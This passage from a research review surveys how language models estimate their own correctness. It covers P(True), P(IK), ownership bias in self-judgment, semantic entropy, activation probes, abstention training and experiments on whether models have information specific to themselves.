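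*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with Google's Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. It used d′, the distance in standard deviations between a judge's responses to right and wrong answers. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell them apart. The model's d′ was 1.67 when it judged its own answers. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers, its d′ was 2.57 for plausible ones and 5.08 for unrelated ones.

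Kadavath and colleagues add that a language model's input usually doesn't mark which text the model wrote and which text someone else supplied. They thought this might make self-evaluation harder, or at least ambiguous. Chat assistants do have this information, because developers train them on conversations in which special markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used these markers to test whether the apparent author of an answer affects a model's confidence in it. They showed six open models an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer, placed in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. P(True) averaged 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference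 ranged from 7 points for Qwen3 30B to 31 points for Gemma 3 4B, and was about 8 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Calibration was also worse in that case, with an average ECE 0.098 higher. They call this ownership bias and recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is.

This reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Across three ways of asking, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the assistant.

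The lack of this information, which Kadavath and colleagues saw as a possible handicap, may therefore have helped their base models, because the models could not favour an answer for being their own. This is uncertain because the 2026 comparison covers only models trained further as assistants.

In the MMLU experiment, the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so most of the answers were not ones the model had chosen. This isolates the effect of the label. *Verification Mirage* (2026) covers mistakes that models actually made, on questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from themselves and from others. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it. At these ratios,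 a judge that accepts 30% of other models' errors would accept 50% to 79% of its own.

A gap in knowledge could cause this even if the answer weren't labeled as the model's own, because whatever led the model to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right on a second reading. Presenting the answer as the user's would not fix that problem, but using a judge with different gaps might.

### Loss and entropy

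A model's token probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right, even when it isn't asked to judge that answer. An appendix to the Anthropic study tests three signals based on these probabilities. They can rank answers or questions, but they aren't probabilities of being correct, so they can't be calibrated as they stand.

The signal that takes the least computation is the average token loss. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a low average means the model gave the tokens in its answer high probabilities. The researchers calculated it for the answer sampled at temperature 0, which takes the most probable token at every step. They averaged the loss instead of adding it up because harder programming problems need longer programs, and a sum would partly measure length. The average distinguished right answers from wrong ones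 to some extent on TriviaQA and HumanEval.

Another signal is the entropy of the answers, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many different ones:

H(A | Q) = E[ −log P(A | Q) ]

Here Q is the question, A is an answer sampled from the model, and E is the average over such answers, which the researchers estimated from 200 samples per question. They reasoned that a model should keep giving the same answer if it knows it and make up different ones if it doesn't. The entropy was lower, on average, for the TriviaQA questions that the model got right.

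The researchers also put 30 samples into a single context and calculated the average token loss over all of them. If the samples repeat each other, the later ones are easy to predict and the loss is low.

On HumanEval, entropy became a worse signal as models grew. Larger models solved harder problems but often did so with a variety of correct programs. For example, a function that returns the largest number in a list can call a built-in function, loop through the list, or sort it and take the last item. A model that writes each of these a third of the time has an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10, although every program works. A weaker model that writes the same faulty program nine times out of ten and a second program the other time has an entropy of only 0.33. The loss on 30 samples in one context also got worse with size on HumanEval, probably for the same reason. Kadavath and colleagues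 concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially as models get larger.

### Semantic entropy

The trouble on HumanEval is that entropy counts different wordings as different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed calculating it over meanings instead. Their method samples about ten answers and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a much smaller language model makes this decision. If c is a group of answers with the same meaning and p(c) is their total probability, the semantic entropy is

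SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

with the sum running over the groups. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94. After the first two answers are merged into one group with probability 0.9, the semantic entropy is only 0.33.

Kuhn and colleagues tested this with OPT, an open base model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. Just counting the different meanings among the ten samples gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the ten samples had an average of 1.89 different meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

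P(True) did far worse in this comparison, but Kuhn and colleagues tested it with smaller models than Anthropic's 52B and, for lack of computing power, with ten worked examples instead of twenty. Ordinary entropy was also at a disadvantage in the 2022 study, because Kadavath and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and Kuhn and colleagues found that entropy measures worked best at 0.5.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on 30 combinations of tasks and chat or instruction-tuned models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Unlike the few-shot version of P(True), it also needs no graded examples. However, P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the researchers thought it might become more competitive for very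 capable models.

Semantic entropy detects only some kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. If the model has learned a common misconception, it gives the same wrong answer every time, so semantic entropy is low and the error goes undetected.

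The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to the question of when a television service was launched, and so reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. The grouping rule works better for sentences than for programs, which might have to be run on the same inputs to check whether they are equivalent.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticizes semantic entropy, the 2023 measure, for lacking a proper theoretical basis and derives it from the theory of uncertainty in classification. Under this derivation, semantic entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread in the outcomes themselves, and not epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information. This helps explain why semantic entropy can be low when a model is consistently wrong.

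### Can models catch their own errors?

Asking a model to check its answer takes an extra prompt, so the check is only worth using if it does better than the probabilities that are available anyway. Phalod's *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself* (2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions with five small open models. Each model chose the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token, then judged its choice as true or false. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling right choices from wrong ones. ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult reasoning questions.

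| Test and model | Probability of the chosen option | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 |

The large gain on ARC-Challenge is partly due to a weak baseline, since 0.555 is barely better than chance. Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them often gave a stronger baseline. On TruthfulQA, the check did worse than the baseline for three of the models shown, and TinyLlama's score of 0.363 means that it tended to rate its wrong choices above its right ones. The wording of the check also mattered. Qwen-1.5B's score rose from 0.548 to 0.620 when the prompt described the task as auditing an answer. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA is likely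 to use it both when choosing an answer and when judging it. Semantic entropy also misses such errors.

Even where self-checking works, a model can miss most of its errors. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. When shown its own answers, it confirmed 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the confirmed answers would raise accuracy to about 82% and discard about 9% of the answers. The rejections are more informative, since about five in six of the rejected answers were wrong.

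The researchers then asked the model for a second answer, and accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Both times, the model chose the most probable token at every step, so random sampling can't explain the gain. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. In an earlier study, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral to reconsider their answers to questions about causal judgement, logical fallacies and statistical puzzles. The second answers were often less accurate overall than the first.

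Kumaran and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They used the activations at the line break after the answer, before the model had read the request to check that answer. The classifier predicted the model's later verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers alone, the AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from the model's stated confidence and token probabilities.

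These figures show that the model's verdict is largely determined before anyone asks for it. They don't show that the model has hidden knowledge of the truth, because the classifier predicts the verdict and not whether the answer is right. The wrong answers that the model changed provide better evidence of hidden knowledge. In Gemma, the activations predicted which of these changes would produce a right answer with a modest AUROC of 0.614, while the model's outputs did no better than chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC from activations was higher, at 0.774.

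In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, and they also became able to assess other models' solutions. Kadavath and colleagues had tested P(True) without such training, using only the prompt.

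## P(IK): predicting in advance whether a question can be answered

A model can estimate P(IK) from the question alone, whereas P(True) requires a proposed answer. If the question is who the third US president was, P(IK) should be high for a model that nearly always answers Jefferson and low for one that usually answers Monroe. When P(IK) is low, software could save work by looking up a source or passing the question to a stronger model before the first model writes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues obtained P(True) from prompts alone, but they trained their models further to predict P(IK).

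### How the training works

The researchers considered two ways for a model to report P(IK). In the first, they asked "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and trained the model to write a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the second, they added a value head, an extra output that returns a single number and is separate from the outputs that predict the next token. They had hoped that, with written percentages, the model could use worked examples in the prompt to adapt to new kinds of question. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they used the value head from then on, though they thought the written version was worth another try. The value head also makes it easy to read a score at any point in a text.

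Training on TriviaQA took three steps:

1. The researchers put ten other trivia questions and their answers before each question, and sampled 30 answers at temperature 1.
2. They turned each graded answer into a training item that paired the question with a label, "I know" if the answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones therefore appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".
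3. They fine-tuned the whole model together with the head, reading the head's output only at the last token of the question and minimizing the cross-entropy loss.

The cross-entropy loss on an item is −log of the probability that the model gave to the item's label. For a question with k right answers out of n, a model that outputs the probability p has a total loss of

L(p) = −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

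If k of the n sampled answers to a question are correct, the loss for a predicted P(IK) of p has slope −k/p + (n − k)/(1 − p). The loss is lowest where this slope is zero, at p = k/n, and this fraction is the ground-truth P(IK). With 20 correct answers out of 30, the best prediction is 0.67, even though each label is only yes or no.

The ground-truth P(IK) is estimated from 30 samples per question, which gives a standard error of about 0.09 for a question that the model gets right half the time. The labels are therefore noisy, and the researchers found that training in unusually large batches (7,680 items) was important. Kumaran and colleagues later calculated P(IK) from 20 samples per question, to check that the signals they found in Gemma's activations did more than reflect how well the model knew each question.

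On trivia questions held out from training, the 52B model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and did well at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Smaller models were less well calibrated. The training loss rewards good calibration on familiar questions, so other kinds of question are a harder test.

### From trivia to other tasks

The table gives the 52B model's results after training on TriviaQA alone and after training on four tasks (TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python function synthesis). The model never trained on GSM8k. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

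| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python function synthesis | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The Brier scores compare P(IK) with the yes-or-no label, so even a perfect forecast would not score zero. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a P(IK) of 0.6 is exactly right, but it counts as an error of 0.4 because the label is "known".

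The predictor trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems in nearly the right order, but it was poorly calibrated because its probabilities were at the wrong level. Its AUROC was 0.928, higher than on trivia questions. Its Brier score was 0.194, not far from the 0.25 of always predicting 50%. Training on arithmetic improved the AUROC by only 0.06 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. The ranking may be less impressive than it looks, since a predictor could order many of the problems by the length of the numbers.

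The predictor did worse on LAMBADA, where it gave low scores to nearly all the passages although the model could fill in many of the missing words. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always predicting 50%. If every passage had received a P(IK) of 0.1, a Brier score of 0.431 would mean that the model knew about 53% of the answers. Anyone who used this predictor to decide when to trust the model would have rejected many correct answers. Training the predictor on LAMBADA itself largely solved the problem.

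On GSM8k the Brier score is misleadingly good, because the 52B model got most of the problems wrong. The AUROC is more informative, and rose from 0.624 to 0.752 when the predictor was trained on four tasks. Calibration improved too, but the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The gain may come from the variety of the training data, or just from the arithmetic in it, since GSM8k's word problems also end in calculations. The researchers did not separate these explanations. In the four-task columns, only the GSM8k row measures transfer, because the predictor had trained on the kinds of question used in the other tests.

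Among models trained to predict P(IK) on trivia alone, larger ones generally had higher AUROCs on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. The researchers tested only the 52B model on GSM8k because the problems were so hard.

### Articles and hints

P(IK) should rise when the prompt contains information that helps answer the question. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52B model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the model's P(IK) training had not included articles in the prompt.

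They repeated the test with TriviaQA questions, which come with relevant Wikipedia articles, and cut very long articles to 7,000 tokens. The articles raised the average P(IK), and shorter ones raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text. This supports the idea that the predictor takes account of the article, but it doesn't establish calibration, since the score could have risen too far. The test also compared relevant articles only with no article, so any encyclopedic text might have raised the score somewhat.

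The experiment with GSM8k hints has a better control. The researchers added a worked solution after each problem and cut it off at various points. P(IK) generally rose as the model received more of the solution, and it rose more consistently for the predictor trained on four tasks than for the one trained on trivia. They then varied the kind of hint. Good hints, which led to the right answer, raised P(IK) most. Bad hints, which were the 52B model's own solutions with wrong final answers, raised it less. Distracting hints, which belonged to other problems, lowered it. P(IK) therefore depends on the content of the added text as well as its presence.

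If bad hints mislead the model, an ideal P(IK) would fall below its value without a hint, so the rise after them is still a mistake. When the model judges a bad hint, the task is also much like judging its own wrong answer in the P(True) tests, since the same model wrote the faulty solution.

### When guessing looks like knowledge

Ground-truth P(IK) counts right answers, and a model can give a right answer by luck. Owain Evans, a co-author of the May 2022 study, gave Kadavath and colleagues the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". Of the numbers in that range, 74 are composite (all except 1 and the 25 primes). A model that doesn't know what "composite" means could pick numbers from the range at random and have a ground-truth P(IK) of about 0.75, so the table above would count the question as known.

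One possible fix is to rescale the success rate, as Kadavath and colleagues did with accuracy on BIG Bench. If g is the rate for a random guess and p is the measured rate, the rescaled value is (p − g)/(1 − g), which is 0 for a guesser. But an open question has no list of options, so g depends on what counts as a random answer. A random answer to Evans's question might be drawn from the numbers up to 100 or from all the words in the language.

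Lucky guesses matter little for trivia, where a random name is hardly ever right, but a lot for yes-or-no questions. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) therefore avoided multiple-choice questions and used only questions with many possible answers, such as a person's year of birth. Even without lucky guesses, P(IK) is a forecast of whether the model will answer correctly. That makes it the right quantity for deciding whether to rely on the model's next answer, but only indirect evidence of what the model knows.

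### Later predictors and new kinds of question

Anthropic did not release code for P(IK), so later researchers built their own versions on open models. Most of these versions use a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged.

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a simplified P(IK), a logistic regression trained on the model's last hidden state with 400 questions per dataset. It did well on the kind of question it was trained on but failed when the questions changed. Its average AUROC was 0.687, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy. The comparison is slightly unfair to P(IK), because the 2022 version fine-tuned the entire model and because a trained probe, unlike semantic entropy, needs no sampled answers.

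Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested an even simpler probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, averaged them separately for the questions that the model went on to answer rightly and wrongly, and took the difference between the two averages:

w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

A new question with activations h gets the score (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. This score ranks questions but isn't a probability. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained only on TriviaQA.

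| Test | Lowest and highest of six models | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.708 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.880 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.835 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.770 |
| GSM8k | 0.499–0.601 | 0.499 |

The pattern resembles the 2022 results, in which a predictor trained on trivia also ranked simple arithmetic well and word problems poorly. Here the probes trained on trivia were close to chance on GSM8k, and training them on more trivia questions did not help. Probes trained on GSM8k itself did better, so the activations do contain information about these problems, but the direction that separates known from unknown trivia does not capture it. On trivia, only about 160 training questions were needed for robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540.

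Other work on correctness probes is less encouraging about transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and failed on tasks markedly different from their training tasks. Combining several probes did not make them reliable. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, although a separate probe for each dataset worked. More varied training data had helped in 2022, and here training on several datasets together raised the average AUROC from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B, though the smallest GPT-2 gained almost nothing.

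How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on each of three datasets, tested them on the other two, and measured how far they beat a baseline that always predicts the more common label. Llama's probes beat it by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 on the others. Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse than the baseline, on average, on the datasets they weren't trained on. Gemma's probes had done better than Qwen's on their own datasets, so good results there don't show whether a probe will transfer.

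Fine-tuning can go further than a probe on a frozen model. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict whether a given answer was correct, as a trained counterpart of P(True). A probe on frozen activations beat the standard methods on multiple-choice MMLU, but not when the model had to write out its answer. For written answers, the researchers needed LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and so changes the activations. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to outperform methods that only prompt or sample the model. The researchers also had to keep the tuned model's predictions close to the original's, which reduced the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 and hardly changed the AUROC.

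Most organizations can easily grade a thousand answers, so poor transfer is an obstacle only when the questions aren't known beforehand, as with a general assistant whose users may ask about anything.

### What an early prediction misses

A model's success is harder to predict before it answers than after. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), probes on Llama 3 8B's activations at the end of the question had an AUROC of 0.77 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 at the last token of the answer. In mathematics the gap was much wider, at 0.72 and 0.95. *HARISSA* (2026) reports 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it on medical questions. Part of the difference is unavoidable when a model samples its answers, because P(IK) is the same for every attempt at a question and so can't distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones.

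Long reasoning seems to make the prediction harder. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations recorded before the model's first output token and tested them on mathematics problems. One of their models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three settings for how much it reasons. They took the most common of five answers as the model's answer.

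| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The model became more accurate with more reasoning, while the linear probe became worse at predicting which problems it would solve. A small neural network recovered much of the lost performance at the highest reasoning setting. However, it did much worse than the linear probe at predicting the model's success rate on each problem, so it's unclear how much of the predictive information remains. One plausible reason for the decline is that success depends more on what happens during the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) took readings early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer. These readings helped distinguish right from wrong attempts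 at the same question, but added little to a measure of question difficulty when comparing attempts at different questions.

Imperfect predictions can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of several models and sent each problem to the model with the highest value of p − λc, where p is the model's predicted chance of success, c is its cost and λ is the weight given to cost. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this method matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its highest setting and cost about 70% less. On GSM8k, where several models were equally accurate, it selected a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 94.5% for $0.34, compared with 94.4% for $2.40. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics would work for code.

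### Training models to say "I don't know"

A predictor's score is separate from what the model tells its user, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found some connection between the two. A few of their models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Those questions had even lower probe scores than the ones the models answered wrongly.

Stronger models rarely do this. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave frontier models explicit permission to abstain and warned them of severe penalties for errors. They typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. A model that is right with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only if

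p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than about 99% confident. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time would average −9.1 points per question, while always abstaining would score 0. The study attributes answering when abstaining would score better to training that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, since guessing then never does worse than abstaining.

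*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) put the penalty into the training, with poor results. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8k with the reward just described. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering every problem gives a lower average reward than abstaining once the penalty exceeds 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. With penalties below that value, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of held-out problems, about as often as before training. With a penalty four times as high, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that it had previously solved in all eight attempts. At that penalty a model should answer when it is more than about 90% sure, as it probably should have been on many of those problems. The training changed how often the model answered but did not teach it which problems to answer.

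This result comes from one small model on one kind of question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded several models for abstaining and found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Another approach gives the model information about each question separately, much as the 2022 training did. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples several answers to each question, calculates a knowledge score from them, and uses the score to weight each question in training. It also trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions outside its knowledge. The trained models expressed uncertainty when they lacked knowledge and kept their accuracy on questions they could answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) bases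 its reward on how well the model's sampled answers agree in meaning. Like semantic entropy, this reward misses errors that the model makes consistently.

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to give less precise answers when they are less confident, so that a model unsure of a birth year might name the decade. The researchers chose the training answers by checking how much a model's sampled answers agreed and whether it recognized a supplied answer at each level of detail. All the models they tested learned to adjust their precision, including on datasets outside the training set.

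## Self-knowledge or a sense of which questions are hard

A P(IK) predictor can be accurate without containing any information specific to its model. Few people or models can say which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and nearly all can name the first US president. A predictor that had learned only which questions are generally hard would score the first question low and the second high. It would usually be right about its own model and about any other model of similar ability. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their claim is "subtle" because the model could be learning how hard a question is in general.

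Most of the P(IK) results fit the explanation that the predictor estimates how hard a question is. It can be well calibrated on new trivia questions if it recognizes obscure topics, and it can rank arithmetic problems by the length of the numbers. Even the rise in P(IK) after a relevant article or a good hint fits, because both make the question easier for anyone.

Questions that only one of two similar models answers correctly can distinguish self-knowledge from a sense of which questions are hard. Suppose model A answers a question correctly and model B doesn't. If each model's predictor has learned only difficulty, both should give the question the same score. If the predictors have information about their own models, A's should give the higher score. The two models need similar overall ability, because otherwise each predictor could combine the question's difficulty with its model's general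 level, and the scores would differ without any more specific self-knowledge.

### Two models trained on different text

Anthropic's researchers ran this test with two 12-billion-parameter models of identical architecture. They pretrained model A on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict its own P(IK) on TriviaQA. The models got many of the same test questions right and wrong, so the researchers looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly.

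| TriviaQA questions | Mean P(IK), model A | Mean P(IK), model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model had a higher average P(IK) than the other on the questions that it alone got right, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. A difference in overall confidence can't explain this, because the more confident model would have the higher average on both sets of questions. Chance in the selection of questions is also an unlikely explanation. Even if every P(IK) were 0 or 1, which would make the averages as noisy as possible, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.026.

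The predictors therefore had some information specific to their own model, but not much. The average P(IK) was below 0.5 even on questions that the model got right, and the researchers see room for improvement. The gap may understate what the predictors had learned, because these are borderline questions. If both models answer a question correctly about half the time, a perfect P(IK) would be 0.5 for both, and only chance determines which one gets it right in a given sample.

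The averages also don't show where the information came from. A's predictor differs from B's in its training labels as well as its starting weights. Suppose A's pretraining text had more about opera and B's had more about sport. The labels would show that A does well on opera, and A's predictor could learn to score opera questions highly. That would be information about A, but anyone could get it from A's past results without looking inside the model.

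To separate the labels from the starting weights, the researchers trained both models on A's results and both on B's, which gave four predictors.

| Starting model | Predicting A: AUROC | Predicting A: Brier | Predicting B: AUROC | Predicting B: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.1491 | 0.8460 | 0.1582 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.1497 | 0.8717 | 0.1443 |

The two predictors of the same model learned from the same labels, so any difference between them comes from the starting model. If a model has information about itself that its results don't reveal, A should be better than B at predicting A, and B should be better than A at predicting B. B had an advantage of 0.026 in AUROC when predicting itself, but the two were equally good at predicting A. The researchers found a similar pattern when they kept only the questions on which the models differed. Their description of the results as "mixed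 but encouraging" seems fair.

The tie doesn't prove that A had no advantage in predicting itself. Suppose B is a better starting point for any predictor, by an amount g, and each model has the same advantage h when predicting itself. A's lead in predicting A is then h − g, and B's lead in predicting B is h + g. The measured leads of 0.0002 and 0.0257 give about 0.013 for both h and g. But the leads fit just as well if neither model is a better starting point, B has an advantage of 0.026 in predicting itself, and A has none. One pair of models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

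### From calibration to self-knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues argue that a model with calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" must "know something about what it knows". Written out, the argument has four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. **Models can give calibrated probabilities for claims about the world.** The multiple-choice and true/false results support this for large base models, provided that the format suits them.
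2. **Models can give calibrated estimates of their own ability.** P(IK) supports this on familiar kinds of question, after training. On new kinds of question its calibration was often poor.
3. **Good estimates require information about the particular model.** Calibration can't establish this, because a forecaster who always states the model's overall accuracy is calibrated too. Good discrimination can't establish it either, because difficulty may explain it. The direct evidence is the pair of six-point gaps between models A and B.
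4. **The information comes from the model's own internal states.** Only the crossed training tested this in 2022, and it favoured the premise for B and not for A.

How many of these premises the argument needs depends on what "knowing what it knows" means. Students who have seen all their old marks can predict their next ones well, and this is reasonably called self-knowledge. The first three premises are enough for that kind, but introspection also needs the fourth. In practice, whether an estimate comes from past results or introspection hardly matters when the questions resemble those in the training data. It matters on unfamiliar questions, because there are no past results to learn from, but a model with access to its own states could still notice that it has no answer.

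### Predicting one model's errors from another

Later attempts at crossed training used much stronger models and found little or no advantage for self-prediction. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. Given only the question, as in P(IK), Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's success correctly 78.2% of the time. This is a weak test, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about as well.

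When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge (it scores 83.5% on MMLU), which fits the 2022 finding that larger models are better at judging any model's answers. They also trained the much smaller Qwen3 8B on the results of eight models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on one model with the same total amount of data. Much of what such a predictor learns must therefore apply to many models.

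Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that tests on all questions hide any self-knowledge. Their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so someone who knew exactly which questions one model could answer would be right about the other model about 80% of the time. The researchers trained probes to predict a model's success from activations at the end of the question, taken either from that model or from another one. They then tested the probes on the questions where only one of the two models was right, as Kadavath and colleagues had done with A and B.

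The table shows how much higher the AUROC was for a model's own probe than for the best probe on another model, averaged over layers.

| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models differ | HotpotQA, models differ | MATH, models differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
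| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Across the full set of TriviaQA questions, only Gemma had an advantage in predicting itself. On the questions where models differed, all four had a small, statistically significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two sets of factual questions. Results were less consistent on Mintaka, a third factual set, where Qwen 3 32B had no advantage. By the researchers' overall figure, a model's own probe closes about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. They found no advantage in mathematics.

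This test puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If the other model's activations contain a signal about its own success, that signal is misleading on every question where the two models' results differ. But this disadvantage exists only if there is such a signal, so the gap is still evidence that at least one of the models has information specific to itself.

The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and became reliable between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think this suggests that the information comes from recalling facts, which varies from model to model, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. On this evidence, difficulty explains most of a predictor's success on factual questions and all of it in mathematics. The 2022 experiment found similarly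 small effects on trivia, the kind of question on which the later study also found a gap.

### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

Whether an answer is right depends on facts outside the model, so it is hard to detect introspection by testing correctness. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked about properties of a model's output that do not depend on the truth. For example, they gave a model the beginning of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. They trained each model on 30,000 questions about itself and a different model on the same number of questions about the first, then tested both on datasets held out of training.

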